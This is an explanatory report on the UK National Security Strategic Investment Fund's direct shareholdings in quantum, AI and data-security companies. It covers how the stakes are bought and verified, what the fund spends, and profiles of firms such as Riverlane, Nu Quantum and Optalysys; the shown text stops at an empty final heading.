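# The UK National Security Strategic Investment Fund's direct stakes in AI, quantum and deep-tech companies

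## How NSSIF buys direct stakes and how to verify one

The National Security Strategic Investment Fund (NSSIF) is the British government's venture capital fund for dual-use technology (technology with both commercial and national security or defence uses). It buys minority stakes in young companies, invests in private venture funds, and pays companies to test or adapt their products with government users. NSSIF's *What we do* says the fund was founded in 2018 and is a partnership between the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the "NS&D community", meaning the national security and defence bodies that may use the technology.

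NSSIF invests in venture funds in partnership with the British Business Bank, a state-owned bank that supports finance for smaller firms. According to the bank's *Co-investing in advanced technologies*, that money moves through its subsidiary British Patient Capital and its Enterprise Capital Funds programme, while a separate company, British Technology Investments Ltd (BTI), lets NSSIF invest directly. A direct stake is a holding of shares that NSSIF bought itself, while an indirect stake is an interest it holds through a venture fund whose managers chose the company. Older material can blur the two, partly because people often call the whole operation the British Business Bank's fund and because the Department for Business and Trade used to answer for it in Parliament.

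NSSIF's *Our priorities* sets out four technology themes:

- AI and data, which takes in analytics, AI security and assurance, autonomy, financial technology and AI that runs on a device instead of in a data centre.
- Quantum, semiconductors and advanced computing, including quantum sensors.
- Space and communications: satellites, antennas, navigation and timing.
- Emerging technology, chiefly engineering biology, advanced materials and new sources of power.

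Under the quantum heading, NSSIF also says it accounts for at least 4% of all UK quantum investment. It does not say what period the figure covers or whether it includes money invested through venture funds, so the figure cannot be used to estimate the size of a stake in any one company.

### From strategic case to share purchase

According to the British Business Bank, NSSIF's direct investments target firms for which security and defence customers already show demand, or for which NSSIF can foresee it. NSSIF's *Investment Pathways* adds a test of whether the fund's involvement would make a difference. The fund could do so by speeding up a breakthrough, showing through early government adoption that a product has a market, or supporting a market that ordinary venture investors overlook. NSSIF also has financial goals and invests on commercial terms, so on paper a strong security case should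 not make up for poor business prospects.

NSSIF then reviews the company's technology. It presents this step as its advantage over other investors, because it can ask specialists in the security and defence community whether the technology works and prospective users whether they would want it. The public description is brief and doesn't show how thoroughly NSSIF reviewed any particular company.

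If the company passes, NSSIF joins a funding round, a sale of new shares to several investors at once. Investors name rounds by stage, starting with seed, then Series A, Series B and so on. Kanishka Narayan (2026), a minister, said in a written answer to Parliament, *National Security Strategic Investment Fund*, that NSSIF usually invests at seed or Series A, takes a minority stake and tends not to lead. The lead investor sets the main terms of a round and often puts in the most money. So in a typical deal, another investor has negotiated the price, and NSSIF has probably invested less than that investor.

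The purchase goes through BTI. The GOV.UK page *British Technology Investments Ltd* says BTI invests in advanced technology firms through NSSIF and works with DSIT. Its entry in the official company register, Companies House's *BRITISH TECHNOLOGY INVESTMENTS LIMITED*, lists it as a private company limited by guarantee without share capital, incorporated on 12 September 2019. Such a company has no shareholders, only members who promise to pay a sum if it fails. Signs of government control include the civil servants among BTI's directors and its registered office in Whitehall. DSIT (2026), the department's annual report and accounts for 2025-26, includes BTI in the departmental group and names it as a recipient of grant in aid, which is money a department gives a public body to carry out its work. BTI can then spend public money on shares and hold them in its own name. The name to look for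 in a company's list of shareholders is therefore "British Technology Investments", because "NSSIF" may well not appear there.

### What the fund spends

Narayan put NSSIF's direct equity investment in 2024-25 at £8.6m, citing the public accounts. The matching figure in the DSIT accounts is £8.589m, on a capital budget line labelled "Government as Shareholder (ALB) net" (ALB means arm's length body). The line appears to cover BTI alone, because its 2025-26 entries across the day-to-day and capital budgets add up to minus £9.7m, and the department's spending chart shows BTI as a net contributor of £10m. The word "net" implies that money from selling shares is subtracted from the total.

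| Financial year (April to March) | Net capital on the line, £m |
|---|---|
| 2021-22 | 19.05 |
| 2022-23 | 5.54 |
| 2023-24 | 14.65 |
| 2024-25 | 8.59 |
| 2025-26 | −2.17 |
| 2026-27 (planned) | 60.00 |

NSSIF probably bought between £14m and £34m of direct stakes in 2025-26, even though the figure for that year is negative. BTI had a capital budget of £20m and ended the year at minus £2.17m. DSIT attributes most of the gap to a £15.9m gain that BTI made on selling an investment and a £5.1m underspend. The proceeds of a sale can't be smaller than the gain on it, so if the proceeds were deducted from this line, BTI must have spent at least £13.7m on new investments. The upper limit comes from the notes to the accounts, which record £34m of additions to private-sector shares across the whole departmental group, including purchases by the NESTA Trust, a charitable endowment for innovation,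 and by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder. The low end looks likelier, because a £20m budget less a £5.1m underspend leaves £14.9m.

The value of BTI's portfolio is harder to establish, again because DSIT adds BTI's shares to those of the NESTA Trust and UKRI. Together the three held £90m of private-sector shares on 31 March 2026, up from £64m a year earlier, so BTI's own shares were worth at most £90m in 2026. Endole's *British Technology Investments Limited*, a page on a commercial company-data site, shows that BTI alone had total assets of £42.56m at 31 March 2024, including £5.5m in cash. The remaining £37m or so was presumably mostly shares in private companies.

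Much larger sums may follow. In an earlier written answer, *National Security Strategic Investment Fund*, Narayan (2025) told Parliament in December that NSSIF would have up to £330m to invest from 2026-27 to 2029-30, an average of up to £82.5m a year, with no part reserved for defence alone. The answer did not divide the money between direct stakes and venture funds, but DSIT's July 2026 plan of £60m for BTI's line in 2026-27 suggests that much of it will go to direct investment. Both figures are plans, and ministers can revise them or move the fund to another department.

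### Checking a single stake

The best evidence is a statement by NSSIF that it has invested in the company. Its website has a portfolio list, but Narayan said only that the site gives details of "many" of the companies, so a missing name is only weak evidence that NSSIF has no stake. A listing can also go out of date. BTI made its £15.9m gain by selling a holding that DSIT does not name, and any report that still lists that company in the portfolio could now be wrong.

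The next source to check is the company's own funding announcement. It is good evidence that NSSIF took part, since a start-up would be unwise to claim a government shareholder it doesn't have. It usually doesn't show how much NSSIF paid, because such announcements tend to give one total for all investors. "With participation from" means that the investor bought shares in this round, while "existing investors include" may mean only that it bought some in an earlier one.

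Company filings take more work and can settle more. A British private company must file a confirmation statement with Companies House at least once a year, and these filings identify its shareholders and their holdings. When it issues new shares it also files a return of allotment, which gives the number of shares and the price paid for each. A reader can use the two together:

1. Find BTI's holding in the last shareholder list before the round and in the first one after it.
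2. Take the difference, which is the number of shares that BTI acquired in between.
3. Multiply by the price per share in the return of allotment for the round.

The result is an estimate of what BTI paid, and it is far better than any you could get from a press release. It can still be wrong if BTI bought some shares from an earlier investor at another price or acquired them by converting a loan. If the company has a foreign parent, outside investors may hold their shares in the parent, and those holdings won't appear at Companies House. The separate register of "people with significant control" is little use here because it generally covers only holdings above 25%, which a small minority investor won't have.

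Commercial databases rank last among the sources because they copy from filings and press releases with a delay and sometimes with errors. In November 2025, for example, Endole's page on BTI listed five people as directors but recorded further down that two of them had resigned the month before. The accounts it drew on were then almost 20 months old. Database entries can also differ simply because they use different definitions of NSSIF. One that merges the fund with BTI could give either 2018 or 2019 as the founding year, and one that includes companies held through venture funds will list far more holdings than one that leaves them out.

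### Three ways to misread the record

NSSIF's direct stakes are easy to overstate because its indirect portfolio is so large. By June 2023, according to a government answer republished on the parliamentary records website Parallel Parliament, NSSIF had committed £220m to venture funds backed by the British Business Bank. Of that, £92m had reached 217 companies, an average of about £424,000 each. Data analytics and AI had received £28.6m, financial technology £21.7m, cyber security £14.0m and quantum technology £2.1m. Fund managers picked these companies and the funds held the shares, so an indirect interest does not mean that the government itself "holds shares" in a company. NSSIF may separately have bought shares in some of the 217, but that would need its own evidence.

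Work programmes can also be mistaken for direct stakes. These are research and development contracts, separate from any share purchase, in which NSSIF pays a company to test or adapt its product with government users. The British Business Bank's *Investment stories* describes three collaborations of roughly this kind. NSSIF staff tested Element, a secure messaging platform, in their daily work, which led to new features. NSSIF helped Codility, which sells online tests of technical skill, to develop an aptitude test for people with little or no experience. It also worked with Oxford Space Systems, which makes satellite antennas that unfold in orbit, on a plan for new products. Despite the page's title, none of the three accounts mentions a share purchase. NSSIF may still own shares in these companies, but confirming that would require other evidence.

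The third error is to treat the size of a round as the government's contribution. A headline about a "government-backed" raise of tens of millions can give the impression that the state paid most of it, when NSSIF's annual spending on direct stakes may be a fraction of that one round. That annual spending can be worked out from the accounts.

### An upper limit for one round: Riverlane, August 2024

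Riverlane, a Cambridge company that works on quantum error correction (methods for catching and fixing the frequent errors of quantum computers while they run), raised $75m in August 2024, about £59m at the time. Suppose that NSSIF bought shares in that round and paid for them in the same financial year, which ran from April 2024 to March 2025. Its direct investments for the whole year came to £8.6m. Even if every pound went to Riverlane, NSSIF's share of the round would be

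£8.6m ÷ £59m ≈ 14.6%,

or about 15%. Other investors must then have supplied at least 85% of the money.

The £8.6m is the weakest part of this calculation because it may be a net figure, as the budget line's label suggests. If so, BTI could have bought more than £8.6m of shares and sold others in the same year. The notes to the DSIT accounts show that the entire departmental group, including the NESTA Trust and UKRI, added £9m of shares in unlisted companies in 2024-25. DSIT rounds to the nearest million, so the true amount was below £9.5m. Riverlane was unlisted, so any purchase of its shares should fall within that total. Dividing £9.5m by £59m gives 16%, which raises the limit by only one to two percentage points.

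Two other assumptions, about when NSSIF paid, could matter more. If NSSIF agreed to pay in instalments, some of its money would fall in a later year, outside this limit. If it had lent Riverlane money earlier and the loan converted into shares in August 2024, the cash might belong to a previous year's budget. Neither arrangement is unusual in venture capital, but without evidence of one, 15% to 16% is a reasonable ceiling.

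The actual share was probably well below it, because the £8.6m covers every direct purchase of the year. If BTI had made a hypothetical five purchases of equal size, each would have cost £1.7m, and the Riverlane purchase would have been 3% of the round.

A share of the round is also different from a share of the company. If the new shares had made up a fifth of Riverlane, an investor that supplied 15% of the round would have received 3% of the company, in addition to any shares it already held.

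The same division works for any other company, using the total for the year in which NSSIF paid, but it is informative only when the round is large compared with that total. It sets no useful limit for a £5m seed round in 2024-25, because BTI could in principle have bought the whole round. The limit is also looser for 2025-26, when the safe total to use is the group's £34m of additions. BTI could have bought up to 58% of a £59m round that year, and a tighter answer would require the company's filings.

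## Quantum companies: what they build and how they were funded

Riverlane is the easiest of NSSIF's quantum companies to follow because it has published its investor lists and dated technical targets. Steve Brierley founded it in 2016 while he was a research fellow at the University of Cambridge. It supplies error-correction technology to companies that build quantum computers, but doesn't build the computers itself.

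### How quantum error correction works

An ordinary computer stores data in bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can also hold a combination of the two, and this should let it simulate molecules and materials far more accurately than existing computers can. But every kind of qubit now in use is delicate. *Riverlane joins the quantum unicorn club with $140M in funding* (Wheatley, 2026) lists slight changes in temperature and the vibrations of someone walking nearby among the things that can disturb qubits. In mid-2024, Riverlane (2024) put the limit for the best machines at a few hundred operations before failure, while Brierley told the AFP news agency that it was around 1,000 (Pheby, 2024, *After AI, quantum computing will have its 'Sputnik' moment*).

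Engineers can protect a qubit by spreading its information over several qubits and measuring only how those qubits relate to one another. They can't keep a spare copy, because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state, and they can't measure the qubit directly, because that destroys the combination of 0 and 1 it holds. In a version with ordinary bits, engineers would store a 0 as 000 and check only whether neighbouring bits agree. If the middle bit flips, giving 010, both comparisons fail, which points to the middle bit. A stored 1 that went from 111 to 101 would produce the same pattern, so the checks locate the error without revealing the stored value.

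Quantum codes need more kinds of check than this, but the cycle is similar. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Riverlane raises $140m to tackle quantum computing's error problem* (2026) describes it roughly as follows:

1. The machine encodes one logical qubit, the unit that the calculation uses, across many physical qubits.
2. It repeatedly measures auxiliary qubits placed among them. The resulting error signals, which engineers call syndromes, show where something has changed.
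3. A decoder, which is ordinary electronics or software, infers which faults most likely produced those signals.
4. The controller corrects the fault at once or records the correction and allows for it in later operations.

The conference abstract *Integrating Riverlane's Deltaflow QEC stack with Rigetti's QPU* states that the decoder needs both high throughput and low latency. Throughput is the rate at which the decoder processes measurements. If a machine produces a round of measurements every microsecond and the decoder needs 1.1 microseconds for each round, the decoder will be about 90,000 rounds behind after one second, and the backlog will keep growing. Latency is the time it takes for one answer to come back. Some operations depend on the result of an earlier correction, so a slow answer leaves the computer waiting even if the decoder keeps up on average.

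Deltaflow, Riverlane's main product, does the decoding in step 3 and passes the result to the controller. It combines chips, decoders and a compiler that translates between physical and logical qubits. The current version, Deltaflow 2, runs on a reconfigurable chip, and Riverlane reports that it decodes a round in under a microsecond. The best latency figure comes from a test with Qblox, a Dutch maker of control electronics. *Altera Riverlane QECi Protocol on Agilex FPGAs* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Qblox completed the full loop from error signal to correction in 6.9 microseconds. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, the largest configuration took about 12 microseconds, and the test used emulated qubit measurements. The test therefore shows that the electronics are fast, but not how well the decoder copes with the noise of a real machine.

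### When NSSIF bought into Riverlane

NSSIF first invested in Riverlane before April 2023, but no announcement gives a more precise date. That month, Riverlane raised a £15m Series B led by Molten Ventures, a London-listed venture investor. Capacity Media's *Quantum startup Riverlane raises £15m* lists NSSIF among the "returning investors", so NSSIF must already have held an interest of some kind.

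There were two earlier rounds. Inside Quantum Technology's *Draper Esprit Leads $20m Funding Round in Quantum Computing Firm* mentions a £3.25m seed round in June 2019. NSSIF can't have bought shares in that round through BTI, its investing company, because BTI did not exist until that September. The $20m Series A, led by Draper Esprit (now Molten), followed in January 2021. The release from Amadeus Capital Partners (2021), one of the investors, names three existing backers but does not mention NSSIF.

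That omission is weaker evidence than it looks, because the release also leaves out Parkwalk, another investor, which the law firm Taylor Wessing (2021) says it advised on the same round. NSSIF may have joined the Series A without publicity. Or it may have bought shares, or made a loan that later converted into shares, during the two years before the Series B. Riverlane's shareholder lists at Companies House for those years should show which.

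The evidence is clearer for Riverlane's next round, a $75m Series C announced on 6 August 2024 and led by Planet First Partners, a European sustainability investor. The company's release, republished by Cambridge Enterprise, the university's commercialisation arm, lists NSSIF among four existing investors that "also participated". This is good evidence of a direct stake, since the company names NSSIF itself as the buyer. The round seems to have grown afterwards, since Riverlane (2026) gave its size as $85m in March 2026. That would slightly lower the ceiling of about 15% on NSSIF's contribution.

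On 30 November 2026 Riverlane announced a $140m Series D at a valuation above $1.2bn. Planet First Partners led again, and the new investors included the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. *Quantum Startup Riverlane Raises $140 Million At $1.2 Billion Valuation* (Alois, 2026) does not list NSSIF among the investors. It also omits Amadeus, Altair and the Singaporean investor EDBI, which all took part in the Series C, so there is no particular reason to think that NSSIF has sold its shares. If NSSIF kept them and bought no more, its percentage of the company will have fallen by roughly a tenth as Riverlane issued new shares, though its holding is probably worth more than before.

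Rigetti, a Nasdaq-listed American maker of quantum computers, disclosed that it invested $15m in Riverlane's Series D (Rigetti, 2026). That is 11% of the round, but it buys at most 1.25% of Riverlane at a valuation of $1.2bn or more. Neither NSSIF nor Riverlane has disclosed what NSSIF paid for its shares.

### The target of one million operations

Riverlane raised the Series C to carry out a plan it had published a month earlier, and it is going to miss the plan's main target, which was for quantum computers using Deltaflow to run one million error-free operations by the end of 2026. That means logical qubits that fail about once in a million operations, compared with once in a few hundred or a thousand on the machines of 2024. Riverlane planned four generations of Deltaflow, for 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and one million operations.

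In its March 2026 roadmap, Riverlane pushed back its target of a million operations by perhaps three years, to "before the end of the decade". It expects to reach a billion by the early 2030s and a trillion from 2033. There is no sign in the coverage of the Series D that any machine has since reached a million operations with Deltaflow.

In July 2025 Riverlane installed its second-generation system, Deltaflow 2, in a commercial data centre next to a computer built by Oxford Quantum Circuits (OQC). *Riverlane Integrates Second-Generation QEC Technology With OQC Quantum Computer* (2025), a company release carried by The Quantum Insider, describes real-time correction "across thousands of operations". That is in line with the 10,000 planned for this generation, and about a hundredth of the 2026 target. Riverlane has also connected Deltaflow to a 36-qubit Rigetti processor and decoded its errors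 in real time. Government grants, set out in UKRI's *Quantum Missions pilot competition*, support the work with both manufacturers and are separate from NSSIF's shares.

The company's most striking result comes from a simulation of Riverlane's Local Clustering Decoder, which Abbas Ziad and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in December 2025. They modelled a superconducting machine whose main problem was leakage, where a qubit slips out of the two energy levels that store information and continues to disturb its neighbours. A decoder that adapts to warnings of leakage could reach a million operations with a code distance of 17, while a non-adaptive one needed 33. Code distance is the smallest number of faults that can corrupt the logical qubit undetected. The study used the surface code, whose standard layout needs 2*d*² − 1 physical qubits for a patch of distance *d*. The adaptive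 decoder therefore reduces the number of physical qubits per logical qubit from 2,177 to 577, a saving that Riverlane rounds to 75%.

The published results do not show this improvement on hardware, although the March release's statement that the decoder "enabled some quantum computers" to improve in this way could suggest otherwise. The saving also depends on leakage being the dominant fault.

The delay may not be Riverlane's fault, because a decoder can't deliver a million operations until the company's customers build a machine with enough good qubits. But Riverlane's dates have been optimistic for a while. At its Series B, it was aiming for a decoder chip suited to a trillion operations by the end of 2025. Brierley now says useful large-scale machines could arrive "as early as the end of this decade", some years before the 2033 date in the roadmap.

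### Nu Quantum: linking processors with light

Nu Quantum, another Cambridge spin-out, wants to join several quantum processors into one distributed computer, because it may be impractical to put enough qubits for a large machine in a single processor. This requires entangling qubits in separate processors, which means putting them in a shared quantum state that neither has on its own. In the usual method, each processor emits a photon (a particle of light) entangled with one of its qubits. The two photons meet at a detector, where the right joint measurement leaves the qubits entangled.

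Cambridge Enterprise's *Nu Quantum secures £7M to build the networking infrastructure for quantum computers* lists NSSIF as a new investor in Nu Quantum's £7m pre-Series A round, which Amadeus, Expeditions Fund and IQ Capital led together. The company closed a $60m Series A in December 2025, according to Amadeus Capital Partners' *Nu Quantum Raises $60M Series A for Quantum Computer Networking* (2025). National Grid Partners, the venture arm of the energy network company, led that round. NSSIF's *Nu Quantum raises $60m Series A to accelerate quantum networking* confirms that the fund took part and was continuing its support. Both Nu Quantum and NSSIF name the fund as an investor, which is about as strong as evidence of a direct stake gets without the filings.

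Nu Quantum's technology is still at an early stage, despite the size of the round. Physics World's *New day dawns for quantum computing in the UK* describes the company's three-year project with the National Quantum Computing Centre, the government-funded laboratory at Harwell, to build a system that entangles qubits in different machines. Nu Quantum told NSSIF that the technology isn't yet ready to attract industrial customers, and that early government purchases help it raise private money in the meantime.

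### Delta.g: measuring gravity with falling atoms

Delta.g makes a sensor that is closer to ordinary use than any of the computers. It drops clouds of atoms and measures tiny differences in how strongly gravity pulls on them, as the University of Birmingham's *Spinout Delta g raises £1.5m to build gravity gradiometry platform* explains. Those differences depend on the mass nearby, so the sensor can detect a large tunnel under a road, which is less dense than the ground around it. The hard part is separating such a weak signal from vibration, tilt and magnetic interference.

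Delta.g spun out of the University of Birmingham in 2023 after ten years of research and £20m of public funding. It delivered its first next-generation sensor to the Department for Transport in March 2025, according to the University of Birmingham's *Spin-out*. That September it raised a £4.6m seed round led by Serendipity Capital. NSSIF's *Delta.g Secures £4.6 Million to Advance Quantum Sensing* confirms that NSSIF took part and lists navigation without GPS and underground imaging among the technology's uses.

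NSSIF may have been a much more important investor in Delta.g than in Riverlane. An investment of £1m would have covered 22% of Delta.g's round but less than 2% of Riverlane's Series C. If Serendipity invested more than NSSIF in Delta.g's round, as a lead investor often does, NSSIF invested less than £2.3m.

### ORCA, Quantum Motion and Photonic

There is less evidence on the other three companies. ORCA Computing builds computers that calculate with photons. It has installed 11 systems in data centres, the first of which was sold to the Ministry of Defence in 2022. It is testing them in generative AI, where it adds a quantum component to existing models, for instance to detect anomalies, and in optimisation for logistics such as supply chains. ORCA told NSSIF that both were "showing promising results", but gave no figures.

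NSSIF calls ORCA a portfolio company, which probably means it holds a direct stake, but it doesn't say when or in which round it invested. ORCA's chief executive, Richard Murray, says NSSIF helped with workshops and introductions to defence users, which it could have done without owning a share.

Quantum Motion, a British company, makes qubits from single electrons in silicon, an attractive material because chip factories already make silicon devices in huge numbers. Photonic, a Canadian company, also uses silicon, but its qubits sit at light-emitting defects in the crystal, so optical fibre can link its processors. Its plan for linking processors overlaps with Nu Quantum's.

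For both companies, the reported link to NSSIF comes from an investor database, Fundable, which lists them among the fund's notable investments. The entry dates NSSIF to 2012, six years too early. It also gives the British Business Bank's website as the fund's own, so it could have listed one of the bank's holdings as NSSIF's. But most of the other companies it lists, including Riverlane, Nu Quantum and Delta.g, either name NSSIF in their own releases or have raised money in fundraising that NSSIF announced. NSSIF's *Sitemap* also lists a profile of Photonic's founder, Stephanie Simmons, which is a further hint of a link to that company. Both stakes are probably real, but neither is confirmed as direct.

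| Company | Round with NSSIF | Date | Lead investor | Direct stake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riverlane | £15m Series B | April 2023 | Molten Ventures | Yes |
| Riverlane | $75m Series C | August 2024 | Planet First Partners | Yes, company release |
| Nu Quantum | $60m Series A | December 2025 | National Grid Partners | Yes, NSSIF statement |
| Delta.g | £4.6m seed | September 2025 | Serendipity Capital | Yes, NSSIF statement |
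| ORCA Computing | Not identified | – | – | Probable: "portfolio company" |
| Quantum Motion | Not identified | – | – | Unconfirmed, database only |
| Photonic | Not identified | – | – | Unconfirmed, database only |

NSSIF announced no new quantum investment between April and October 2026. NSSIF's *News* reports a July investment in Duality Technologies, which sells privacy software. Duality Technologies is separate from the similarly named Duality Quantum Photonics, a Bristol company that builds quantum processors.

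### NSSIF's share of UK quantum investment

In early 2026 NSSIF said that it held 17 "direct and indirect quantum positions" and had represented around 4% of total UK quantum investment in 2024. It doesn't say how many of the 17 are direct. If all the reports are right, the six companies above and Infleqtion, an American firm that Fundable also lists, would account for seven. The rest would be holdings through venture funds, or direct stakes that have attracted little notice. The 17 positions may also cover fewer than 17 companies, since NSSIF could count a company twice if it holds stakes both directly and through a fund.

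The 4% is harder to interpret, because NSSIF gives neither the total nor its own contribution. Riverlane's Series C alone was worth about £59m, so if the total includes it, 4% comes to at least roughly £2.4m. A maximum is harder to estimate. Narayan's figure for all NSSIF's direct investment in 2024-25 is £8.6m, and if all of it had gone to quantum companies, total UK quantum investment would have been £215m. But the calendar year 2024 also includes three months of the previous financial year, when NSSIF was spending faster.

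The 4% could also include money invested through venture funds, but this probably adds little, since only £2.1m had reached quantum companies that way by June 2023. It would make a bigger difference if "represented" meant the full value of the rounds NSSIF joined. Riverlane's £59m would then be 4% of a total of almost £1.5bn. That seems far too high for one year in the UK, so NSSIF is more likely to be counting its own money.

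## AI, data security and advanced computing companies

Outside quantum technology, NSSIF has invested in Duality Technologies and Optalysys, which work on the same gap in data security. Ordinary encryption protects files in storage and in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt a file before processing it. Whoever runs that computer, or breaks into it, can then read the contents. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a computer process data without decrypting it.

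### Computing on data that stays encrypted

Suppose a bank gives each of three accounts a risk score from 0 to 9, and the scores are 4, 7 and 2. A security agency wants the score of the second account. It may not tell the bank which account it is investigating, and the bank may not hand over the whole list. They could use this toy scheme, a much-shrunken relative of one that cryptographers published in 2010:

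1. The agency picks a secret key, 1,001. It writes its choice as 0, 1, 0, with the 1 marking the account it wants, and disguises each digit by adding a random multiple of 10 and a random multiple of the key. The 1 becomes 1 + 20 + (8 × 1,001) = 8,029. The two zeros become 5,035 and 3,043.
2. The bank receives 5,035, 8,029 and 3,043, which tell it nothing without the key. It multiplies each by the matching score and adds the results: (4 × 5,035) + (7 × 8,029) + (2 × 3,043) = 82,429.
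3. The agency divides 82,429 by 1,001 and keeps the remainder, 347. The last digit, 7, is the score it wanted.

The random multiples of 10 are called noise, and they grow with every operation. Here the largest was 40 at the start and the total was 340 at the end. If the noise pushes the remainder past 1,001, the agency gets a wrong answer. Multiplying encrypted numbers by each other adds much more noise than multiplying them by ordinary scores, as the bank did here. The encrypted 1 in this example leaves a remainder of 21, so multiplying three such numbers gives 9,261, far above the key. Real schemes therefore use enormous numbers or long polynomials, and many of them periodically reduce the noise through bootstrapping, a step that takes a lot of computation. A real system would also mask the bank's reply, because in the toy version the agency could work out the other two scores from 82,429.

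All this makes FHE slow on ordinary chips, since a single multiplication turns into thousands or more. Bdaily's *Leeds tech specialist to “revolutionise” secure computing via £21m funding* (2023) puts the slowdown at around a million times, which would stretch a one-second calculation to eleven and a half days. This is only a rough guide, because the slowdown varies a lot with the calculation and the figure comes from three-year-old coverage of Optalysys's own fundraising.

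### Duality and Optalysys

Duality sells software that combines fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) with two faster methods, confidential computing and federated analytics. In confidential computing, the processor decrypts data only inside a sealed area that the machine's owner can't read. This runs at close to normal speed, but customers have to trust the chip's design. In federated analytics, each organisation analyses its own data and shares only the results, which can still reveal information about the people in the data. Customers can presumably use FHE only for the parts of a job where neither faster method is safe enough.

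NSSIF announced its investment in Duality on 20 July 2026. Both NSSIF and Duality's chief executive, Alon Kaufman, described the company as part of NSSIF's portfolio, which is good evidence of a direct stake. NSSIF described the deal only as a "strategic investment" and did not give the amount, round or lead investor. Neither side published measurements of how fast Duality's software runs.

Optalysys, founded in Leeds in 2013, is trying to speed up hardware for fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) by computing with light. Most FHE schemes store data as long polynomials, which are usually multiplied using a Fourier transform or a closely related transform. Optical components can perform a Fourier transform on a beam of light in a single pass, so optical computing in principle suits FHE.

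On 22 January 2026 Optalysys (2026) announced a £23m extension of its Series A. Northern Gritstone, a venture firm that invests in the North of England, led the round, and NSSIF took part with imec.xpand and Lingotto Horizon. NSSIF probably first invested in this round, because Clarke's *UK optical hardware firm raises £21 million for encryption* lists only the other three as investors in the original 2023 Series A.

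There is little evidence yet of what Optalysys's photonic chips can do for encryption. In 2025 the company launched LightLocker Node, a server for encrypted blockchain applications, but it says the server uses fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) "in digital form". Sales would therefore be evidence of demand for encrypted computing, but not that light speeds it up. Optalysys raised money in 2023 specifically to apply its technology to FHE, but now presents FHE as one application alongside generative AI. NSSIF seems to care more about the original purpose, since it headlined its news item on the round with "privacy-enhancing technologies".

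NSSIF may hold an indirect stake in Optalysys through Northern Gritstone, in addition to its direct one. NSSIF's *Partners* lists Northern Gritstone among the venture firms in which the fund has invested.

### Refute: detecting disinformation

Refute, a London company, sells software that looks for early signs of online manipulation and recommends a response. NSSIF's *Refute raises £5 million seed round to advance AI‑powered counter‑disinformation capabilities* describes attackers who mix bot farms with influencers, use AI agents to automate whole campaigns, and target companies as well as governments. Influencers make detection harder because they are real people with real followers and don't behave like bots.

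Refute announced its £5m seed round on 27 January 2026. According to Amadeus Capital Partners' *Counter disinformation company Refute raises £5M seed to combat hybrid warfare threats* (2026), Amadeus led the round, and NSSIF, Playfair, Episode 1 and Osney Capital took part. If Amadeus invested more than NSSIF, NSSIF paid less than £2.5m. NSSIF has also invested in funds run by Amadeus, Episode 1 and Osney, so it may also hold indirect interests in Refute, depending on which of each firm's funds bought the shares.

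Tech.eu's *Refute raises £5M seed round to address disinformation threats* (2026) mentions Refute's existing work for government and commercial clients, but the funding announcements include no results from it. The most useful figure would be the false-alarm rate. If 100 of 100,000 accounts belonged to a coordinated campaign, a detector that caught 99 of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the genuine accounts would raise 1,098 alerts, 999 of them false. A customer would also want to know how early the warnings come, since a warning is much less useful once a false story has spread.

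### Mutable Tactics: coordinating drones

Mutable Tactics, based in Cambridge, is developing software that lets one operator direct several drones, even when communications fail. Tech.eu's *British defence tech outfit Mutable Tactics raises over $2M in pre-seed round* (2026) describes the software as a "decision-layer" between the operator and the machines. It turns a commander's instructions into actions for each drone, so a mixed fleet can work as a team. Vestbee adds that the software combines machine learning with rule-based reasoning, and that human operators set the limits of the mission.

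Seraphim Space, the lead investor, announced Mutable Tactics' $2.1m pre-seed round on 4 March 2026 in *Mutable Tactics closes pre-seed funding round to help military defence drones operate* (Martin, 2026). NSSIF, Koro, Entrepreneurs First and Transpose also contributed. The whole round was worth about £1.6m, so NSSIF's share is probably one of its smallest direct purchases. The fund usually invests later, in seed and Series A rounds.

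In March 2026 Mutable Tactics still had to test the software with two European governments and prepare live demonstrations, so there were no field results. The OECD's AI incident monitor lists the project as a potential hazard. The monitor's AI-generated summary, *UK Startup Develops AI for Autonomous Military Drone Teams* (2026), cites reduced human control over each drone, though it does not represent the OECD's official view. Human-set mission limits only partly address this concern, because Mutable Tactics is designing the software for situations where operators lose contact with the drones and can't revise those limits as conditions change.

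### The supply-chain case study

NSSIF lists a case study titled *Leveraging artificial intelligence to map global supply chains*. Its subject is almost certainly Altana, a New York company that uses AI to trace which firms supply which others. Altana (2025) says the Treasury and NSSIF sponsored a pilot of its platform for the British government in 2021. In June 2025, after a competitive tender, the Department for Business and Trade gave Altana a three-year, £8m contract to continue the work.

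There is no public evidence that NSSIF owns shares in Altana. National Technology News' *Altana AI gets $7m to take risk out of supply chains* names four investors in the seed round, and NSSIF isn't one of them. A copy of the $200m Series C announcement on the website doclrogers doesn't include NSSIF among the named investors either. NSSIF may have an indirect stake, because Amadeus led the seed round. NSSIF's own part in the pilot looks like a work programme.

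Altana's project has a better public record than any of the four companies above. *Final evaluation of the Global Supply Chains Intelligence Pilot* (Matthews, 2023), an independent evaluation for the research firm Ipsos, compared the platform with manual investigations. A manual investigation took three to six months and cost £94,000 to £188,000, while one using the platform took a month or less and cost £5,000. The department running the pilot produced these estimates, and Ipsos checked them.

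The £5,000 is the extra cost of one more investigation and excludes the platform itself, which costs about £2.7m a year under Altana's contract. At a saving of £89,000 each, the government would need about 30 investigations a year to cover that. Matthews expected each department to run five to ten, so six departments at the low end would just break even. But he found manual work too slow and expensive to use at that scale, so many of those investigations would never have happened without the platform, and the saving on them is notional. Their value depends on what officials did with the findings. Matthews estimated benefits of 4.5 to 8.5 times the costs for six departments, but he assumed that an operational use was worth £200,000 and a policy use £100,000.

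The pilot appears to have since become a permanent service. Male and Turner (2026), in *Global Supply Chains Intelligence Programme*, report that it has informed major policy decisions and won a government analysis award in 2025, though giving every department access to the same data has been difficult.

### How much of the portfolio is AI

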